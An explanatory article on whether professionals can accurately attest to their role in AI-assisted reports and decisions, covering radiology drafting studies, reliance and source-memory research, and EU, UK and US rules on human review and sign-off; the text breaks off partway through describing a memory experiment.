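# Can humans accurately attest to their role in AI-assisted decisions?

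## What signing off on AI-assisted work claims

An attestation is a formal statement by a person about their part in some work, such as what they wrote, decided or checked. Professionals made such statements long before AI, for instance when a senior doctor vouched for a trainee's notes. They now also make them about medical reports, court filings and journal articles for which an AI system supplied much of the text or suggested the conclusion. Sign-off means approving work so that it takes effect, and it may include an attestation or only a name. Hospitals, courts and journals depend on both because they rarely watch the work as it happens and have to ask the person who did it. The accuracy of the answers depends on the signer's memory and honesty, and also on what the signer was claiming, which may not be obvious.

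### One signed X-ray report

In an example from radiology, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a generative model that drafted X-ray reports in live care at Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system between November 2023 and April 2024. When an X-ray came in, the model used the image, an earlier image for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name to produce a draft in a median of three seconds. The radiologist opened the draft in the usual reporting software, verified and edited it, and signed. The researchers compare this to a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's report.

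The analysis covered 11,980 reports that radiologists completed in this way. In the median chest report, the radiologist made 31 word changes (substitutions, additions and deletions) for every 100 words of the draft, so at least 69 of every 100 drafted words remained unchanged in the signed report. For X-rays of other body parts, the median was 63 changes per 100 words.

Commercial products are in development. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported in June that Aidoc had won a US "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up regulatory review, for AI that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings. By December, the company had tested the tool in a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases and released the study, but the tool was still investigational, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist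 Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

When a radiologist signs such a report, a reader could take the signature to mean any of four things:

- Authorship, or “I wrote this”. The words are the signer's own.
- Influence, or “the judgement is mine”. The signer reached the conclusion, and the AI did not steer it.
- Review, or “I checked it”. The signer compared the draft with the image and looked for errors.
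- Responsibility, or “I answer for it”. If the report turns out to be wrong, the signer accepts the consequences.

A signature alone doesn't show what the signer is claiming, so institutions assign it a meaning. CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), a manual update from the agency that runs US Medicare, says that if a teaching physician's signature is the only signature on the interpretation of a scan, it counts as a claim to have performed the interpretation personally. eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a section of the US food and drug regulations, instead requires a signed electronic record to show what the signature means, “such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship”.

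Researchers sometimes make all four claims in a single paragraph, though a reader can believe one and doubt another. In the declaration in *Homogeneous Semantic Alignment and Hierarchical Expert Routing for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), the researchers specify the AI's share of the authorship by stating that they used ChatGPT and Gemini to polish language and find literature. They add that they reviewed and edited the output as needed, made and validated every scientific decision independently, and “take full responsibility for the final content of this work”.

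### Reports and commitments

Claims of authorship, influence or review are reports about the past, and they can be false even when the signer is sincere. Accepting responsibility is a commitment, so a radiologist who has forgotten a case by the following week is still responsible for it. A lawyer's signature on a US court filing both makes a report and accepts responsibility. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the lawyer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment", which may be untrue, and takes on a responsibility that he cannot delegate, which binds him whether or not that statement is true.

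A commitment can fail because the signer has no means to make up for the harm or because nobody enforces the promise. Neither failure is an inaccuracy, and tests of memory are not relevant to either.

“I take full responsibility” is poor evidence that anyone took care, because a person can accept responsibility for a text they never read. If signers expect their mistakes to come back to them, they have a motive to check, so the statement is, on average, indirect evidence of review. But mistakes seldom came back to radiologists at Northwestern, who issued corrections to 17 of the 11,980 AI-assisted reports and to 16 of an equal number written before the model was introduced. Even a strong motive would not show whether a signer checked a particular report.

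A patient looking for someone to hold liable needs only the signer's commitment. Anyone relying on human oversight also needs the signer's reports to be true, especially the report that the signer reviewed the work. Human oversight here means arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system.

### What would settle each claim

Authorship is the easiest to settle. An interaction log is a record of prompts, outputs, edits and decisions that the system makes as they happen. Northwestern's system logged every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the timing. Anyone with access can compare the draft with the signed text to see which words came from the draft. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes a design for reporting software that would show the radiologist, before sign-off, whether each passage came from an AI model, a measurement,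 an earlier report or findings that the radiologist had confirmed.

Such a log misses anything done outside the system it covers, such as a paragraph the signer pasted in from a chatbot on a phone. It also has to record which person wrote which words, as well as which words came from the AI. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a trial in which junior radiologists modified AI-generated reports and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised them, so a single signed sentence could contain words from the AI and two doctors. Where no log exists, institutions tend to ask for a statement instead, so they rely on the statement most where nobody can check it. The University of Virginia, for example, tells senior doctors on systems without an audit trail to state that the interpretation is theirs (*Wright Teaching Physician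 Documentation*, 2024).

Even a perfect log of a radiologist's typing would not show how much the AI influenced them. One radiologist may keep the drafted sentence "no pneumothorax" (no air trapped around the lung) because any radiologist would have dictated that stock phrase. Northwestern's model had learned from the hospital system's own past reports, so this harmless overlap was probably common. Another radiologist may rewrite every sentence but keep the draft's mistaken diagnosis. Counting changed words would make the first radiologist look more dependent on the AI than the second.

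Whether an AI influenced a decision depends on what the person would have decided alone. Researchers study this through reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the AI's output, measured from behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because people may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Agreement with the AI is not enough to show reliance. Suppose that an AI's draft and the signed report both say there is no pneumothorax. The draft changed nothing if the radiologist would have seen none anyway, but it led to a missed diagnosis if the radiologist would have spotted a small one. The signed text is the same in both cases, and the logs may be too.

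Experimenters get around this by having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants did this and could then revise their answer. Reliance is good when a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one, and bad when they drop a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. One widely used scoring scheme leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because there is no way to tell whether the person would have followed the AI if they had disagreed.

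In ordinary work, the signer usually sees the draft before forming a judgement, so there is no unaided judgement to compare with the final one. The DeepSeek trial approximated this comparison by having two junior radiologists read each patient's images, one with the AI's report and one without. But radiologists also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. When colleagues graded the Northwestern reports for clinical accuracy without knowing which had started from a draft, they agreed unanimously on only 61% of them. Comparing large groups averages out such differences and gives a good estimate of how much a tool sways its users in general, but it does not show whether the tool swayed a particular radiologist on a particular image. For a single signed report, the claim “the judgement is mine” can therefore be false without anyone, including the signer, being able to tell.

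That sentence also has a weaker reading, in which the judgement is the signer's if they considered the matter and endorsed the conclusion, wherever it came from. The Supreme Court's phrase about a lawyer applying his own judgment fits this reading at least as well as the stronger one. The influence claim is then close to a claim of thoughtful review, and evidence that the AI changed the signer's mind does not refute it.

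Review is hard to verify for a different reason, which is that it consists largely of looking and thinking, and these leave few traces. People usually measure time instead. Northwestern's radiologists took a mean of 160 seconds to document a case with a draft and 189 seconds without one. They may have saved those 29 seconds by typing less or by looking less, and we can't tell which from the totals. A very short time can show that no real review took place, since nobody can read a long document in two seconds, but a long time is little evidence that the reader was paying attention.

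The quality of the result is no better a guide to whether someone checked the draft. The Northwestern graders found no difference in accuracy between reports with and without a draft, which is compatible with either careful or cursory checking. When drafts are good, a person who approves them unread will usually approve something acceptable. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI-generated preliminary chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. A failure to check shows mainly when the draft is wrong, so the most informative test is to give reviewers a draft with a known error and see what they do.

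Such a test can expose automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and rubber-stamping, the approval of an AI output without real review. Automation bias can affect people who are trying to check and would truthfully say they tried. Fluent prose may encourage both problems. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI systems that write up medical consultations, warns that a note that reads like a clinician's own may discourage the scrutiny needed to find its errors.

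### How a report of one's own part fails

Suppose a log shows that the AI drafted a paragraph the signer claimed as their own. The signer may have been dishonest, but there are two other possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The signer may not know which parts of the work were theirs. Source memory is memory for where an idea or text came from, as distinct from memory of having encountered it. A radiologist may remember a sentence about a shadow on the left lung but be wrong about having dictated it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) draws on a long-standing psychological account in which people infer a memory's source from its contents, such as the setting and traces of mental effort, rather than recalling a stored label. When those clues are weak, they rely on how familiar or easy the text feels. AI text that a person edits in their own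 document, in something like their own style, offers few clues. In the paper's experiment, using AI made people worse at naming the source a week later. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people can also disclose their own idea as the AI's and lose credit for it.

A signer's certainty doesn't help much either. A well-calibrated signer is one whose confidence matches how often they are right, so if they are 90% certain about each of 100 sentences, they will be right about roughly 90 of them. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which confidence about sources only weakly tracked accuracy, so a firm "I remember writing that" is weaker evidence than a court or an editor might suppose.

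Signing a declaration soon after the work protects against forgetting, but it can't reveal an influence the signer never noticed. If an AI draft steered a radiologist's eye away from a small abnormality, for example, the radiologist may never have noticed. In that case, an interview five minutes later would reveal no more than one a year later.

Alternatively, the signer knows what the AI did and conceals it, perhaps to avoid a penalty or take the credit. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie, 2025) describes an earlier finding called the "AI ghostwriter effect": writers tend to attribute AI-generated text to the AI privately but not to disclose it publicly. Whether that is deceit depends on the setting. Few people expect a politician to name a speechwriter, but a journal that asks its authors about AI use expects a truthful answer.

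Finally, the signer and the reader may mean different things by the same words. "Reviewed" may mean that the signer read the text through, or that they checked each finding against the image. "Language polishing" can cover anything from commas to whole paragraphs. Some people measure a contribution in words and others in ideas or decisions. Yukita and colleagues note that scholars of collaborative writing had failed to agree on such terms well before language models. AI has left more room for misunderstanding. In their account, writing used to consist of planning, composing and reviewing, but delegating now often replaces composing. Someone who regards the planning as the real work will say "I wrote it" in good faith about a text they did not compose.

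A signer's statement may contradict the log because the signer is concealing AI use, understands the question differently, or misremembers. The mismatch looks the same in each case, but an investigator can learn more by changing the conditions under which people answer. If signers admit to more AI use once they can no longer be penalised for it, some of them had been concealing it. If answers change when the question narrows from "did you review this?" to "did you open the image again after reading the draft?", signers and investigators had been using "review" differently. Errors that remain after both changes, and that hurt the signer about as often as they help, suggest honest mistakes of memory.

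## What laws and professional rules ask people to state

Most laws on AI-assisted work govern what people do, and only a few require them to describe it afterwards. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many AI systems but won't require the overseer to sign a statement about it. An applicant for a US patent, however, signs an oath about who made the invention. Both kinds of rule depend on at least one of the four claims (authorship, influence, review and responsibility), even where nobody has to state it in writing.

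The rules also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. Some require a fact to be true, such as that a doctor reviewed a file, and sincerely believing that the review happened is not enough. Others ask only what the person believes, so someone who signs "I believe these facts are true" and is wrong about the facts has still told the truth about their belief. The rules for US lawyers combine the two, because lawyers who sign vouch for a belief that they formed after reasonable checking.

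| Rule | What a person must state | Claims it depends on | If the person is honestly mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing | The ability to review | Makes no difference to the provider's duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) exemption | Who holds editorial responsibility | Review, responsibility | The exemption fails if no real review took place |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing | Influence, review | The decision still counts as automated |
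| US Rule 11 | A signature on each filing | Review, responsibility | No breach if the checking was reasonable |
| US judges' AI certificates | Whether AI drafted text, and that someone checked it | Authorship, review | Depends on the order's wording |
| English statement of truth | Belief that the facts are true | Responsibility for the facts | No contempt of court if the belief was honest |
| FDA test for decision-support software | Nothing | The ability to review | Makes no difference |
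| California SB 1120 | The name of the professional responsible for a denial | Influence, review | Breach if the professional did not really decide |
| US patent oath | Belief that one is an inventor | Authorship of the idea | No offence, but the patent may need correcting |
| US copyright registration | What the human author contributed | Authorship | The registration normally survives |

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

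The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit among the high-risk uses. The Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, covers the design of high-risk systems. It requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

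Article 14 does not itself require anyone to sign a statement, and for most systems it does not require anyone to review a particular output. A provider that builds a usable override and explains the system's weaknesses has met its duty, even if one overseer then approves every output without reading it. The provider's compliance does not depend on whether that overseer sincerely believes they stayed alert.

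The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Here the duty applies to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or person using an AI system in a professional capacity. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requires two reviews, and "separately" implies that the first checker should not influence the second, because a second checker who simply follows the first adds little. If both checkers only glanced at the match but sincerely believe they verified it, the deployer has probably not met the condition, since it concerns what the checkers did. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

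Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must cover the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from such a log who confirmed a match, but not how carefully they checked it.

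The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If a job applicant complains after a year, the log may therefore be gone, leaving only the recruiter's recollection. Police who use a system to identify people in recorded footage must document each use in the case file, and they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

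These duties fall on organisations, so an employer that sincerely but wrongly thinks its overseer is competent still breaches Article 26. The Act is more lenient about training in general. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

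That amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now has two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
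- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for deployers' duties. In December 2026, then, a European employer using AI to sort CVs is not yet under the AI Act's oversight and logging rules, and a hospital using a high-risk AI device has more than a year and a half to wait.

### Published text that needs no AI label

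Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that used AI and omits the label is in effect claiming to meet both conditions. Readers may not notice this claim, since an unlabelled article may also contain no AI text.

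Signers and readers often understand "review" differently, so the definition in the guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July is useful. Under the guidelines, human review is a deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. A grammar check does not qualify, and neither does "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor's sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. The public should also be able to easily find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

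In one of the Commission's examples, a civil protection agency can publish an AI-generated safety warning without a label if an official approved it first and the agency is responsible for it. In another, a website must label its AI-generated articles because a second AI system reviewed them and the human editor only corrected the grammar. The Commission also excludes a consultant's advice to a client from the rule because the consultant doesn't publish it. The same reasoning would exclude a radiology report in a patient's file. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't cover most of the signed professional work in hospitals and law firms.

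An editor who wrongly believes that a colleague checked the facts cannot rely on the exemption, because it depends on the review that was actually done. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when setting the fine, so honesty may still reduce it.

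The Commission has approved a voluntary code of practice that publishers can follow to show compliance. Under its first draft, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, deployers relying on the exemption would have kept logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval. Under the final code, signatories without existing media standards need a written policy, staff to carry out the reviews and a named holder of editorial responsibility, but they do not have to document each review. A regulator who asks whether anyone checked a particular article may therefore have to rely on the editor's word.

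### Decisions that are "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The restriction does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, so lenders and employers have a reason to say that a member of staff decides.

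Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, that member of staff needs the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data and must make more than a token gesture. The organisation should also record how far a human takes part and at what stage. Nobody has to sign a statement, but the organisation's position depends on claiming that a person reviewed the decision and that their judgement influenced the outcome.

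The EU's Court of Justice interpreted automated decisions broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. It held that a German credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly", according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. A bank employee might look at the score before deciding on a loan, but the score determined the result "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

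The court relied on how lending decisions usually turned out, and no employee had to report on their own thinking. This is a reasonable way to assess a whole lending process, but an employee can agree with a score without having relied on it.

In a September 2025 case, Austria's data protection authority examined an energy supplier that had confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection, the blog datenschutz-notizen reports. It could do this without asking anyone what they remembered.

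Cases are harder when an employee did look at something. In 2023 Uber argued before Amsterdam's Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The employees may well have believed they were reviewing the cases, but that belief did not make their involvement meaningful. Uber has since faced an €825 million fine, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects with Article 22. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) adds that Uber owed people meaningful human involvement even though it had built the system itself, because Article 22 does not follow the AI Act's division between developers and deployers.

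People affected by an automated decision can also ask how it was made. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, so a general description of the software is not enough.

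The scope of the rules is still unsettled. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring set for EU*, reported that the court would also consider how far they extend to online retailers that use automated risk scores. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, has chosen automated hiring decisions for joint enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

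### The UK's looser version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted on the law blog Inside Privacy). An organisation can now make many significant decisions automatically if it tells people, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

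UK law now also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidance sets out three conditions: the system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human is meaningfully involved. To be meaningfully involved, a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome, according to an article on recruitment published by the legal directory Chambers.

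Authority and timing are fairly easy to establish from job descriptions and system settings. It is much harder to establish whether the person used that authority in a given case, and a manager who honestly overrates the reviewers' role is not exempt from the safeguards. The ICO's draft impact assessment of May (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance was still not final on 13 November, when *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) listed the ICO's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

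### Signatures in court

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has long required lawyers in US federal civil cases to sign the documents they file. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge and belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have or will likely have evidence behind them. The rule has no AI provision and does not require the signer to have written the document. A partner can sign a brief written by a junior colleague or a chatbot if the partner checks it adequately.

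A lawyer who cites a non-existent case in good faith has therefore not necessarily broken Rule 11, but good faith alone is no defence. The test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked further, and looking up a citation takes little time. Some courts are more lenient when the judge raises the matter without a request from the other side. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2003 that, in such cases, a judge can sanction a lawyer who had no chance to withdraw the document only after finding bad faith. Since 1993, a law firm has normally shared liability with the lawyer who signed. This change reversed the result of the Supreme Court's *Pavelic* decision but left the signer's own duty in place.

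The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model ethics rules most states have adapted, addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024. It applies existing duties, such as competence and candour, to lawyers' use of AI. How much a lawyer should check the output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas may need to check less than one who uses it to summarise contracts. Lawyers must tell clients about AI use if asked, and in some other circumstances, such as when the output will influence a significant decision in the case. A lawyer violates the ABA's rule on candour by *knowingly* making a false statement to a court or failing to correct one, but can violate the duty of competence while acting in good faith.

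Several judges have gone beyond Rule 11 and required a statement about AI. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the best-known order in May 2023. Lawyers in his court had to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check anything it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Lawyers filed the certificate at the start of a case, so it was a promise about future work and did not depend on memory.

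Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania instead required a report on work already done. From June 2023, anyone who had used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing had to disclose it and certify that every citation was accurate. Read literally, that covers the AI inside a search engine or spell checker, which a lawyer may use without knowing it, so an honest lawyer could easily file an incomplete disclosure. Lawyers can more safely certify the citations, because they can check each one just before signing.

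No certificate of this kind applies throughout the federal courts. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed one in November 2023 but dropped the plan in June 2024 after lawyers objected. Individual districts set their own rules. The Eastern District of Texas reminds users of AI that they must review and verify its output, while a local rule in the neighbouring Northern District requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. A lawyer who practises in both districts therefore has to make an authorship claim in only one of them, even when the work is done the same way.

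England and Wales have no general duty to declare AI use in court documents. In guidance for judges updated in October 2025, the judiciary takes the view that lawyers who use AI responsibly do not usually need to mention it. In June 2025, the High Court held in *Ayinde* that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. That year the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, set up a working group to consider whether lawyers need specific rules on preparing court documents with AI.

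English procedure contains two relevant formal statements, although neither was written with AI in mind. The first is the statement of truth, in which a party or witness declares a belief that the facts in a document are true. A false statement is contempt of court only if the person made it "without an honest belief in its truth". Someone who signs a chatbot's false account of events is therefore not in contempt if they sincerely believe it.

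The second applies to trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes. Since April 2021, witnesses there have had to confirm that the statement contains only their personal knowledge and recollection, "in my own words". On important disputed points, they must also state how well they remember matters and whether documents have refreshed their memory. Witnesses are therefore claiming both authorship and freedom from influence. A witness who lets AI turn rough notes into polished prose may find it hard to confirm that the words are their own. If their memory has absorbed a detail from the draft, they may also sincerely but wrongly confirm that the statement contains only their own recollection.

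### Clinical records and insurance denials

In US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service must authenticate each entry about it in the patient's record. A radiologist must sign reports of "his or her interpretations". These rules predate generative AI and do not require a separate statement about who or what produced the draft. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report vouches for the interpretation as their own, however much of the wording came from the software.

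A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note recording an examination that never took place has made a false record, even if the doctor believed the note was accurate. Whether the doctor faces penalties for a false bill depends on their state of mind. The US False Claims Act covers people who know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth. It does not cover innocent oversights, although the doctor may have to repay the money. Habitually signing notes unread is harder to defend as innocent, even if the doctor did not know that a particular note was wrong.

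Some states have added explicit duties to review. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, works like the EU's labelling exemption. Clinics must put a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Both laws depend on whether the review happened, so a doctor who remembers reading a message but only opened it does not meet the condition for California's exemption.

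The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a test that is closer to Article 14 of the AI Act. Under a 2016 law, software that gives clinicians recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The agency assesses the software's intended use and what it shows the clinician. It does not check whether clinicians review the basis for each recommendation, and they sign no statement that they did. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, so a system that drafts reports from X-rays remains a medical device even if it clearly shows the basis for its reports.

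The most direct rules on who must decide concern insurance denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. This identifies someone to answer for the denial, but the law also depends on that person having reviewed the file and made the decision.

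Suppose software recommends a denial and a physician agrees after ten seconds. The physician may sincerely believe that the decision was theirs, but the insurer has still broken the law if the physician never considered the patient's history. If the physician did consider it but the recommendation swayed them, it is less clear whether the insurer broke the law, because SB 1120 allows insurers to use AI as an aid and does not specify how much it may influence the decision.

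Other states set different limits. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review certain denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. This is a weaker form of influence claim, since a director may follow the recommendation if they have also thought the case through. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, prohibits using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". This wording sounds stricter, and compliance is harder to prove because no physician can be sure that a recommendation on the screen played no part.

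### Inventors and authors

Applicants for US patents and copyright registrations have to attest to the human contribution. An inventor applying for a patent signs an oath or declaration that they believe themselves to be "the original inventor or an original joint inventor", and a wilfully false statement is a crime. Only humans can be inventors under US patent law. Guidance from November 2025, which replaced a more elaborate version from 2024, treats AI as a tool and requires that a human conceived the invention, meaning that they formed a definite and permanent idea of it in complete, working form. An inventor who honestly forgets that a chatbot supplied the key idea commits no crime, but the patent may be invalid if no human conceived what it claims. Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to describe the human author's contribution and exclude AI-generated material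 that is more than trivial. Honest mistakes are better protected in copyright, because an inaccurate registration remains valid unless the applicant knew of the inaccuracy and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. Even with a valid registration, the author has no copyright in the parts that the AI wrote.

Medical journals require a similar account, although no statute backs the requirement. Since May 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told authors in its recommendations to disclose at submission whether they used AI and describe how. Authors must also review the output and take responsibility for the whole article. An author who forgets a chatbot session and leaves it out has made a false report, and the editor decides whether to treat it as misconduct or correct it as a mistake.

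## Memory experiments on what came from the AI

Journal authors who declare AI use, inventors who swear they conceived an invention and witnesses who confirm that a statement is in their own words all have to remember where ideas or words came from. Psychologists have studied this kind of memory for decades, mostly by asking people which ideas were theirs and which came from someone else in the room. When researchers asked the same question about a chatbot's ideas, people credited themselves with most of those they had written up in their own words.

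### How people work out a source

According to the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993), people infer the source of a memory from clues such as the setting or traces of mental effort. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. Someone who remembers the taste of the pill probably took it. Traces of effort matter more for ideas, which leave no taste to remember. People may remember struggling to come up with an idea, or they may remember a colleague's voice.

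People also remember what they produced better than what they read or heard. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and it seems to apply to text from AI. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), some participants wrote their own personal goals and others worked with goals written by a language model. Of the 470 participants, 332 came back two weeks later. Those who had written their own goals recalled them more accurately, although the model's goals contained more numbers, deadlines and concrete actions, which should have made them easier to remember. In a small study by Kosmyna and colleagues, described in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), people who wrote essays with a language model were also less able to quote them immediately afterwards.

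Those two results concern memory for content. Producing half of the material does not always help people remember its source. Zindulka and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences the experimenter supplied. The participants later attributed a large share of the material to the wrong source.

### Taking over other people's ideas

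Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is presenting another person's idea as one's own without realising it. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the classic experiment on it in 1989. According to a description quoted in The Marginalian (2014), groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. In the recall test, 75% of the students listed at least one example that another student had given.

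That figure counts people who slipped at least once. Participants took over another person's idea in only 3 to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). Some of those slips may not have been sincere mistakes. Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so a student who ran out may have written down a doubtful one to fill the space. Many later experiments let people leave blanks, but participants still made these errors.

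In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had participants take turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and reported substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had found. The puzzles probably explain much of that difference, since two players searching the same grid find very similar words. But working with a machine evidently did not make the source of each word obvious.

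*Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, judges source monitoring the most plausible explanation. Not all the evidence suggests that the problem is common. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* reports that participants who were asked to invent fictitious examples, so that the material had to be original, did not repeat the ones they had read. It suggests that inadvertent plagiarism may be rare when people are trying to be original. This finding has less bearing on a doctor or lawyer who has to say where an existing paragraph came from than on a novelist inventing a plot.

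### Why improving a text makes it feel like one's own

Professionals who use AI often start from its draft and improve it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested how improving an idea affects memory for its source, though the ideas came from other people rather than an AI. In their first experiment, students in groups of four thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Right afterwards, each student took some of the group's ideas and wrote down three ways to improve each one, imagined other ideas being put to use, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, 27 students tried to list the ideas they had originally come up with themselves, under instructions not to guess.

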